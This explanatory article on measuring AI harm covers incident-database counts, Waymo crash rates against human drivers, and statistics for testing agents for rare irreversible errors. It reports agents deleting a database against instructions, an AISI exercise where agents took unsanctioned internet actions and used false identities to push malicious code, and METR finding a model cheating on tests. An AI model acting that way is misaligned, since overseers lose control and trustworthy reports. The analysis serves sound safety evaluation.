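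The trend could still be right if the figures exaggerate both years equally, which is why Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than totals. But reporting rates may change. If harms fell from 1,000 to 800 while the share recorded rose from 5% to 10%, the list would grow from 50 to 80, and harm would appear to have risen by 60% when it had fallen by 20%.

One of the framework's strengths is its rule for when not to give an estimate. A handful of wrongful arrests after facial recognition are documented in the United States each year, while seven federal agencies alone made about 60,000 searches over roughly five years. State and local police, who make most such searches, publish no comparable total. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that these sources could not support an estimate of wrongful arrests. They also declined to classify AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, because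 nobody outside the firms knows how many attacks fail.

Insurers have tried a rougher version of the same comparison. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) combines several signs of trouble, including AI Incident Database entries, lawsuits and accounts that Anthropic had banned, into an index and compares it with an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew almost fourfold and the use index grew 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

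Those figures look like a large improvement in safety, but they would also be consistent with no improvement if the share of harms that people report had fallen to a fifth of its earlier level over the same period. A drop that steep in two years seems unlikely, though nobody has measured it. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that their incident index is weak and that businesses have reasons to keep AI failures quiet. The lead author works for a company that insures AI systems and therefore has an interest in how risky they appear.

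### When the count is too high

There is also a reasonable case that public counts exaggerate AI harm, most simply because they include duplicates. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American chatbot cases from 2025, they got 77 matches. After they removed repeated entries and articles about the problem in general, only three individual cases remained.

Some entries are also unproven. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by people who help edit the database, explains that it defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event". The database can therefore count near misses, as well as accusations in lawsuits that no court has ruled on. This is sensible for a database meant to help people avoid repeating failures, but it makes the total a poor count of harms.

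An incident total can include security research as well as actual harm. Of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry, only 184 involve a real consequence for a real party. Another 285 are security flaws that researchers disclosed or demonstrations they staged, and only five of those caused real harm. Kumar and colleagues label the two kinds separately and warn that the registry cannot be used to calculate failure rates or rank vendors. Their employer sells security products for agents, which is a reason to check the labels, although the labels make agents look less dangerous than the total alone does.

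Many of the incidents in the scheming study may also have been counted by mistake. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the lowest qualifying score, and only 30 scored seven or more. The model's scores agreed well with those of human experts on 52 test posts, but the model had to find a few hundred genuine cases among 183,420 posts. If it wrongly passed just 0.2% of them, about 370 of the 895 qualifying posts would be errors, and a test on 52 posts is far too small to rule that out. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some posts may be fake or exaggerated, and that it is hard to tell whether a system is scheming or just bad at following instructions.

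Press attention can also inflate a count, because journalists write about AI failures that they would once have ignored. They may lose interest as failures become routine. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting has a much larger effect than extra attention, but this is their judgement and they did not measure it.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that under-reporting is so widespread that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm. This is plausible for broad categories but less safe for narrow ones, as their own search of the AI Incident Database shows. Their software estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful chatbot conversations in 2025 from just 12 entries. Six entries described individual people and three described safety tests. Almost all of the total came from two of the remaining three, one of which was based on OpenAI's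 statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. Those users did not necessarily receive harmful replies, so the lower figure is not a true minimum.

Whether a database overcounts or undercounts can also depend on whether the unit is incidents or people. The AI Incident Database treats the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, which has more than 43,000 recognised victims, as one incident. In a chart of incidents per year, the scandal has the same weight as Incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights and which the editors recorded as a near miss.

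## What do self-driving cars show about counting harm per mile?

Most AI systems lack either a reliable count of harms or a good measure of exposure. Self-driving cars come closest to having both. American regulators require companies to report crashes, and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver. Researchers can therefore compare its cars' crashes per mile with those of human drivers. The comparison is difficult because companies report scrapes that human drivers usually don't.

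### What companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has collected crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order applies to manufacturers and operators NHTSA names, and covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, can do all the driving under at least some conditions. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must stay alert and ready to take over.

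The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025:

| What happened in the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within five days | Within five days |
| None of those, but a vehicle had to be towed | Within five days | No report |
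| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

The deadlines start when the company learns of the crash. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The 2025 amendment mostly loosened the reporting rules. Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021), and there was no damage threshold for automated cars. The amendment also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised this change. A fall in reports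 after June 2025 could therefore reflect the new rules rather than safer cars. By June 2026, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* listed no later amendment.

Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Crash counts for driver-assistance systems can also be incomplete, because most of the cars are privately owned and the manufacturer may never hear about a crash. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to tell it, which can make the company with better records look more dangerous.

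### The 30-second window

Companies must report a qualifying crash if the system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. They must also report the crash if someone tried and failed to switch the system on during that time.

Without such a window, if a system gave up control one second before hitting a parked lorry, the crash would be recorded as a human driver hitting a lorry. In 2022 the regulator reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than one second before impact.

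The window also includes some crashes that had nothing to do with the system. A car at 65 miles per hour travels more than half a mile in 30 seconds, so a driver could switch the system off, leave the motorway and crash while running a red light, and the crash would still be counted. The order has no test of cause, so someone has to filter out these cases later. That is better than leaving out relevant crashes, because researchers can't recover a report that nobody filed.

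In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did this sorting for robotaxis and similar vehicles. They found that in 107 of 977 incidents reported between July 2021 and December 2024, the automation was not driving in the lead-up to the crash. They kept cases in which a safety driver had taken over only to avoid an imminent collision, because the automation had driven the car into that situation. They recommend that the regulator also record who or what was driving immediately before impact.

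### From 372 reports to 64 crashes

Teoh and his co-authors conducted the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. The study is the main independent check on Waymo's safety record, though it was still awaiting peer review in July 2026. The federal data contained 1,692 records, but many were updates or duplicates. After merging these and excluding incidents such as contact with a parking-lot gate, the researchers counted 736 crashes.

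Waymo's cars had 372 crashes while driving without a human driver over about 50 million miles, or 7.4 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. By these figures, Waymo's cars crashed 83% more often per mile than human drivers did.

But that comparison includes nearly every scrape involving a Waymo car and only the human crashes that were reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each Waymo crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They answered "yes" for 25 of the 372 and "maybe" for 39. Together, those 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

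Over the same 50 million miles, Waymo looked much worse or much better than human drivers, depending on which crashes were counted. The favourable result is more credible because it compares similar events, but it depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. The two rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly discarded 139 of the other 308 Waymo crashes. That is unlikely, though a smaller error is possible. Across all companies, 16% of the crashes they discarded had some police involvement. Adding back 16% of Waymo's 308 would reduce the gap from 68% to about 44%.

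News reports often give the unscreened count. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports 797 Waymo crashes in federal records over six months. If those were the first six months of 2026, when Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles, the rate was about 8 crashes per million miles. That is close to the rate of 7.4 in the earlier data, so the larger count would mostly reflect more driving.

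### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo's researchers have published similar comparisons in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) analyzed 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. In their 2025 paper, which covered 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Injury crashes of that type were 96% less frequent, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

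On its website, Waymo applies the same methods to newer data. It selects crashes by severity, since people are more likely to report serious ones, and divides the number of crashes by its driverless miles. It then calculates a crash rate for human drivers from police records and traffic estimates for the same areas, leaving out motorways. Because some neighbourhoods are more dangerous than others, it gives more weight to those where its cars drive most.

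The human rate has to count crashed vehicles, not crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash, but both drivers' miles are in the denominator. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the first figure would make the human crash rate look over 40% lower than it was by Waymo's measure.

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver:

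| Severity of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals are approximate calculations from Waymo's published figures and treat the human rate as exact. The last row has the widest interval because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58 at the human rate.

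### Correcting for crashes that people do not report

About a third of injury crashes in the United States are not reported to the police, according to a federal estimate by Blincoe and colleagues (2023). If a share u of crashes goes unreported, the true rate is the reported rate divided by (1 − u). Waymo uses u = 0.32 for crashes with any injury, which raises the rate for human drivers from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers would be 74% instead of 82%.

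The other two rows of the table include no correction for unreported crashes. If people also fail to report some crashes in which an airbag opens, Waymo's advantage in those crashes is larger than the table shows.

This undercount works in the opposite direction from most of those in earlier sections. Missing records usually make an AI system look safer, but here most of the missing crashes belong to the humans it is compared with. If r<sub>A</sub> is the share of the AI system's harms that reach the record and r<sub>H</sub> is the same share for people, then

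measured ratio = true ratio × r<sub>A</sub> / r<sub>H</sub>

Waymo's cars carry sensors and the company must report, so r<sub>A</sub> is probably close to 1. With r<sub>H</sub> at 0.68, an uncorrected comparison overstates Waymo's injury rate relative to people's by almost 50%.

The 32% is a national estimate with no confidence interval, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Estimates for minor crashes are even less certain. Waymo lists the unreported share of property-damage crashes as 60% in one place on its page and 69.7% in another, citing the same federal study for both.

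### Which people, and on which roads?

The choice of roads can affect the comparison more than the correction does. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 before the correction. The IIHS figure for the wider urban area is 1.27. Much of the difference probably arises because Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars work. That weighting is reasonable for cars that rarely visit quiet suburbs, but much of Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco depends on this statistical adjustment. Without it, Teoh and colleagues found a smaller reduction in injury crashes there, about 76%.

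Across all cities, though, the two methods give nearly the same reduction in injury crashes, 82% and 81%. Waymo's method counts more injuries for both Waymo and human drivers, because it includes minor injuries that IIHS screened out of Waymo's record and adds an estimate of those missing from the human record.

According to Infobae, some critics say the average human driver is too easy a standard, because comparing new cars full of sensors with a fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data provide a partial answer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than the latest human-driven models, so newer equipment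 explains little of the difference. But these are liability claims, which mostly leave out crashes that were the other driver's fault, and the insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo.

Nobody can reliably calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo's cars could be much safer than the average driver but only somewhat safer than a careful one.

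Injury rates also favour robotaxis because the cars are often empty. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. Putting fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving, and the benefit could disappear if empty robotaxis add enough traffic.

These results apply only to Waymo. The IIHS study found 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, but it had no mileage data to calculate a rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead, so it can include every company that files reports. However, a company whose cars had twice as many crashes of every type per mile would have the same mix.

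### RAND's 275 million miles

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's mileage is barely enough to test whether its cars are deadlier than human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The American rate was then 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the answer at 95% confidence is 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

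Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. Those miles include a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but the crash should still count in a comparison with human drivers, because human crash statistics include blameless drivers too.

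Each fatal crash raises the mileage required. So does a lower human rate, and the national figure may be the wrong one for city streets. In the IIHS data, human drivers on the streets studied were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. The required mileage, in millions, is:

| Fatal crashes so far | At RAND's national rate | At the IIHS city-street rate |
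|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 | 136 |
| 1 | 435 | 215 |
| 2 | 578 | 286 |
| 3 | 711 | 352 |

The IIHS rate is the better match, because it counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes on comparable roads, while RAND's counts deaths on all roads. By that standard, 271 million miles would be enough with one fatal crash but not with two. Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show how many fatal crashes there have been.

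Measuring a system's death rate precisely is much harder than showing that the system is no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock estimated that measuring the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, which is more than 40 years of driving at 4 million miles a week. The software would change many times in that period, so the early miles would be weak evidence about the latest version.

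### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash to the federal regulator but left out the dragging. California suspended the company's permits for driverless operation later that month. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the regulator a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete reports. Two months later it admitted to the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

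The omission changed what readers would conclude about the cause of the crash, though it did not change the count of crashes or serious injuries. In the incomplete account, the car could hardly have avoided a collision that another driver caused. The full account included a second failure, which was entirely the car's and which engineers could fix. Regulators eventually saw video of this crash. If it had been less well documented, the company's first description might have remained the only one.

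### What Tesla withholds

Companies can ask the regulator to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for, and the written description of what happened. In public data through 2025, Tesla routinely withheld all three. When the *Washington Post* sued for such details, Tesla argued in a 2025 court filing that competitors could use them to judge how well each version of its hardware and software worked.

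Tesla's argument is reasonable for the version number, since a rival could use it to track which updates had reduced crashes, although the public could use it for the same purpose. The argument is weaker for a sentence explaining that the car was turning left when a van hit it. The order tells companies to mark only the specific confidential words in a description, and a company that withholds every word also hides facts of no commercial value.

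Redactions don't change the crash count, but they prevent the screening that reversed Waymo's result. A researcher who can't read what happened can't tell a scraped bumper from a collision that most people would report. Teoh and colleagues found some redactions in nearly all the descriptions they used, and they recommend a ban on withholding whole descriptions. Tesla's secrecy could even hurt the company, because readers may treat its minor crashes as serious ones.

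### Beyond the road

Some of these methods could be used with other AI systems. A reporting rule based on time rather than blame would work for police, who could report every arrest made within a month of a facial recognition match, even if the officer credits a witness. Operators can also publish how much their systems are used, as Waymo voluntarily does with miles driven.

The miles in a per-mile rate have to match the events being counted, however. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides self-driving incidents from a public database by 23.4 million autonomous miles, but the incidents come from several places and include near misses, while the miles are only from California. The result is 1.67 incidents per million miles, not far from a national human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes, but the paper warns against relying on the comparison.

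The harder problem is that most wrong decisions are less visible than a crash. A crash leaves damaged metal and usually someone who wants compensation, so both sides know it happened. A wrongful fraud flag can pass for a correct one unless someone checks it. Fraud detection also has no equivalent of miles driven. An agency can count its decisions, but to calculate its false positive rate it needs the number of honest claimants, which it does not know.

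Human error rates are also much less well measured outside driving. Police record millions of crashes a year, and surveys and insurance data show roughly how many they miss. Nobody has a comparable estimate for mistaken identifications by eyewitnesses. If the public record contained one in eight of the wrongful arrests that began with a face match and one in four of those that began with a witness, facial recognition would look twice as safe, relative to witnesses, as it really is. If the two shares were reversed, it would look half as safe.

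## How should AI agents be tested for rare and irreversible errors?

Waymo can publish crash rates because its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles. AI agents have no comparable public record, so people have to judge their safety mainly from tests. Tests have an advantage over real use because the tester can examine every action the agent took, including those nobody would have noticed or reported. But testers usually publish a success rate, the share of tasks the agent completed, which is a poor guide to rare disasters.

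### What a success rate leaves out

Suppose two agents each complete 95 out of 100 office tasks, so both have a success rate of 95%. One fails five times by saving a file in the wrong format. The other makes that mistake four times and once deletes the customer database.

Real agents have made serious errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions Replit's AI coding assistant, which deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

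An agent can also do something wrong and still pass a test. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customers' requests to an invented shop and airline. An agent's score depends on whether the company's database matches the correct final state after the conversation, and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the shop's policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still get full marks.

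### Harmful actions per task

A more useful measure is the number of harmful actions per task. The tester lists in advance what the agent must not do, such as deleting data or spending money without permission, and counts each time the agent does one of these things, whether or not it completes the task. The tester should also publish the share of tasks with at least one harmful action, because 20 harmful actions in 1,000 tasks could come from 20 different tasks or from a single one.

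Testers can easily miss some harms if they look at one step at a time. *SEAM* (2026) uses tasks in which the final, irreversible step would harm a third person, but the agent can only see this by combining facts from several screens. For example, an agent might see a dish's ingredients on one page and a guest's allergy on another, and then order the dish. The results come from the server's log of the agent's actions, so they do not depend on another AI model's opinion. Rabanser and colleagues instead had a language model read agents' conversations and look for broken rules. This can catch misconduct that leaves no trace in a database, but they acknowledge that the language model can be wrong. The most common violation they found in customer service tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

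Developers have published some data on irreversible actions in real use, but not the rate at which those actions are wrong. Anthropic classified 0.8% of tool calls, roughly 8,000 in its sample, as irreversible, but this includes correct actions, such as sending a customer an appropriate email. If, hypothetically, agents got 1% of these actions wrong, the sample would contain about 80 irreversible errors. Anthropic's classification also did not distinguish real work from tests.

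OpenAI reports that, in realistic work settings, GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data. This comparison helps customers choose between the two models, but to decide whether to use either, they need to know how often such actions happen.

### How bad is each error?

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the severity of harmful actions by three properties: whether the system offers a way to reverse the action, whether the action affects anyone besides the user, and whether it gives someone new access or powers. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how far someone can undo or compensate for them, but argues that reversibility alone is not enough to judge severity. Deleting a public message does not make its readers forget it, and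 a person may suffer serious harm before any compensation arrives.

Rabanser and colleagues turn severity into a number. A violation counts as 0.25 if it is minor, 0.5 if it is moderate and 1 if it is severe, and the safety score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Rabanser and colleagues' safety score counts only the worst violation in each task. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 40 of 1,000 tasks, with 36 minor violations and four severe ones. The average severity of the violations is 0.325, so the safety score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.325, or 98.7%. This score looks excellent even if the four severe violations were deleted databases. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters, but the safety score is also an average and can hide them too.

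The weights are also open to dispute. In this invented example, two agents have each completed 1,000 tasks:

| | Minor violations | Severe violations | Total if one severe counts as 4 minor | Total if one severe counts as 10 minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Agent B | 0 | 8 | 32 | 80 |

Agent B looks safer with the ratio of four that Rabanser and colleagues use, but Agent A looks safer with a ratio of ten. No statistical method can determine how many wrong refunds are as bad as one leaked medical file, and a hospital and a shop could reasonably give different answers. Testers should therefore publish the number of violations at each level of severity, so that readers can apply their own weights.

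### Repeating the same task

An agent that handles a task correctly today may fail at it tomorrow, because language models produce their output partly by chance. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over all the tasks. If the agent succeeds in c out of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

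pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from c. An agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts has a success rate of 80%, but its pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@3 is 100%, because only two attempts failed. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several drafts and keep the best one, but nobody can make an agent delete a database three times and keep the best deletion.

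In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but only about 25% in all eight of eight attempts (pass^8). Later agents are better but still inconsistent. In *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks in real products, Kimi-K3 had the highest average score. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 88% of the tasks, and all three times on 59%.

Pass^k has to be measured directly because it can't be calculated from the average success rate. If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of success on every shop task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time. Its actual pass^8 was much higher because it succeeded almost every time at some tasks and rarely at others.

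An agent can be consistent and still unsafe. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task, so an agent that fails every time, even by deleting the database, gets the same perfect score as one that succeeds every time. To measure safety, a tester can use the pass^k formula but count an attempt as a pass only if the agent took no harmful action.

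Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models became much more accurate over that time, but their overall reliability score, which excludes safety, improved only slightly. The newest models did break rules less often.

### Knowing when to stop or ask

An agent can avoid many irreversible errors by stopping or by asking the user first, but an agent that asks about everything is useless. A good test therefore includes both tasks the agent should carry out and tasks it should not. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of tasks, written with the help of AI models. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing instruction or a conflict between two records, that makes it right to act on one and wrong to act on the other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or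 always refuses would score zero.

The best of 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly. Some agents recognised the problem too late. In one example, the user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book another. The agent cancels first, finds no suitable replacement, and then explains that the booking has failed, leaving the traveller without a flight. The scoring checks the log of the agent's actions as well as its final message, because a tester who read only the message might think the agent had stopped in time.

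Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, asked ten models to judge whether an agent should take a proposed action or check with the user, and compared their answers with those of three people. The two kinds of disagreement varied a good deal between models:

| Model | Acted when most of the people would not | Held back when most of the people would act |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20% | 29% |
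| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 19% |

Some of these disagreements are matters of opinion. The three people, all computer science students, were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios.

All ten models also stopped to ask the user less often when they carried out tasks with simulated tools than when they judged proposed actions. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A developer who tested only a model's judgement could therefore greatly overestimate its caution. Clear rules may help, since the three models that Pochampally tested with explicit written policies followed them almost perfectly.

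Data from real use show how often an agent asks for clarification or approval, but not whether it asks at the right moments. Anthropic found that its coding agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about 11% of the cases where the agent stopped, it did so to get approval for an action.

### A hundred actions in a row

Errors can add up over a long task. If each of an agent's actions has an independent 99% chance of being safe, the chance that all 100 actions in a task are safe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 99.9% safety per action, the chance rises to about 90%. Raising it to 99% takes about 99.99% safety per action.

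The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, because an agent that misreads its instructions at the start may get every later action wrong. If each task has 100 actions and 1% of all actions are unsafe, the errors could all fall in 1% of tasks, leaving the other 99% safe. They could also be spread so that every task contains exactly one unsafe action and no task is safe. An error rate of 1% per action is therefore compatible with any share of safe tasks from 0% to 99%.

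*Designing for Doubt* points out that an early irreversible action also limits how far anyone can correct the task later. But an agent can sometimes notice a mistake and repair it, and most actions do no lasting damage. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, and an agent gets 1% of those wrong, at most about 0.8% of its 100-action tasks would contain an irreversible error. To find the real figure, a tester has to run whole tasks and count the ones in which the agent did harm.

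### Three hundred clean runs

Suppose an agent completes 300 test tasks without a harmful action. By the rule of three, it could still do harm in up to 1% of tasks, or 10,000 in a million.

A tester can learn more from 300 runs by choosing dangerous tasks. If only 2% of an agent's real tasks could cause irreversible harm, and all 300 clean runs come from that 2%, the upper limit falls to 1% of 2%, or 200 harmful failures per million tasks. This works only if the tester correctly separates the dangerous tasks from the harmless ones. If the agent found an unexpected way to do damage in a task assumed to be harmless, the estimate would be too low.

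The number of different tasks matters as well as the number of runs. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises statistical advice the agency issued in February 2026, recommends that testers state whether a score estimates benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well the system does on the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider range of similar questions from which the test questions are sampled.

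Suppose an agent always succeeds at 40 of 50 test tasks and always fails at the other 10. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, and repeating the test would not change that. But its generalized accuracy could be anywhere from about 69% to 91%, because another 50 tasks might have been easier or harder. NIST found that, for the same reason, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

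Someone who wants to know how often an agent will do harm usually needs a figure that generalizes beyond the test's tasks, because customers will give the agent different ones. The customer service test that Rabanser and colleagues used had 26 of its original 50 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. If those 26 were a random sample of similar tasks, an agent that broke no rules on any of them could still break rules on up to about 11% of such tasks. Running the same 26 tasks a thousand times would hardly reduce that limit.

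Even generalized accuracy covers only tasks and conditions similar to those in the test. If an agent was tested only on airline bookings, its score does not show how it will behave as an office assistant.

### Ten runs out of 122

A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much test conditions matter. AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to win approval for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

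Ten out of 122 is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 14%. But the models behaved very differently:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The 8% therefore depends on how often AISI happened to use each model. If every run had used Mythos 5 and its rate had stayed the same, about 25 of the 122 runs would have included unsanctioned actions. Without Mythos 5, one run in 79 would have included them.

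The runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and AISI says the 19 actions belonged to a few connected lines of behaviour. The interval of 4% to 14% is calculated as if the runs were independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

None of these percentages is an estimate for ordinary use, such as arranging a meeting for a customer, because the test conditions were different. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse in cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. The exercise was difficult, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the permitted limits. AISI also had not specifically told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way or deceiving people.

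The test does show that agents can behave this way without anyone asking them to. This has also happened outside cybersecurity exercises. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal was researching medical spending, and the Claude model that sent the false tip in Philadelphia was making up example tasks. People give agents so many tasks that the rate in ordinary use could be thousands of times lower than 8% and still produce many incidents. At a rate of one in a million, 100 million tasks would include about 100 incidents.

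### Three scores for one model

A tester also has to decide how to score an agent that completes a task by breaking the rules. This choice greatly affected the results when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before the Hugging Face breach. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The test has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

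METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| How cheating counts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
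|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all; METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

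A company deciding how much work it can safely give the model should count cheating as failure. Someone who wants to know what the model could do if it ignored its instructions may learn more from the cheating attempts, although finding a bug in a test is a different skill from doing two months of programming.

Testers should report results with doubtful cases counted both ways, and say how many such cases there were, because a single score hides how much the result depends on how they are counted. If an agent clearly did harm in 10 of 1,000 runs, and reviewers disagree about another 15, the tester can report a rate of 1.0% to 2.5%. Testers should also count cheating separately, because an agent that breaks the rules of a test may break other rules in real work.

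### When the test is too real, or not real enough

Tests under realistic conditions can harm people who never agreed to take part. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two independent testing organisations, including AISI, found more cases in which models tried to compromise outsiders' systems and sometimes succeeded.

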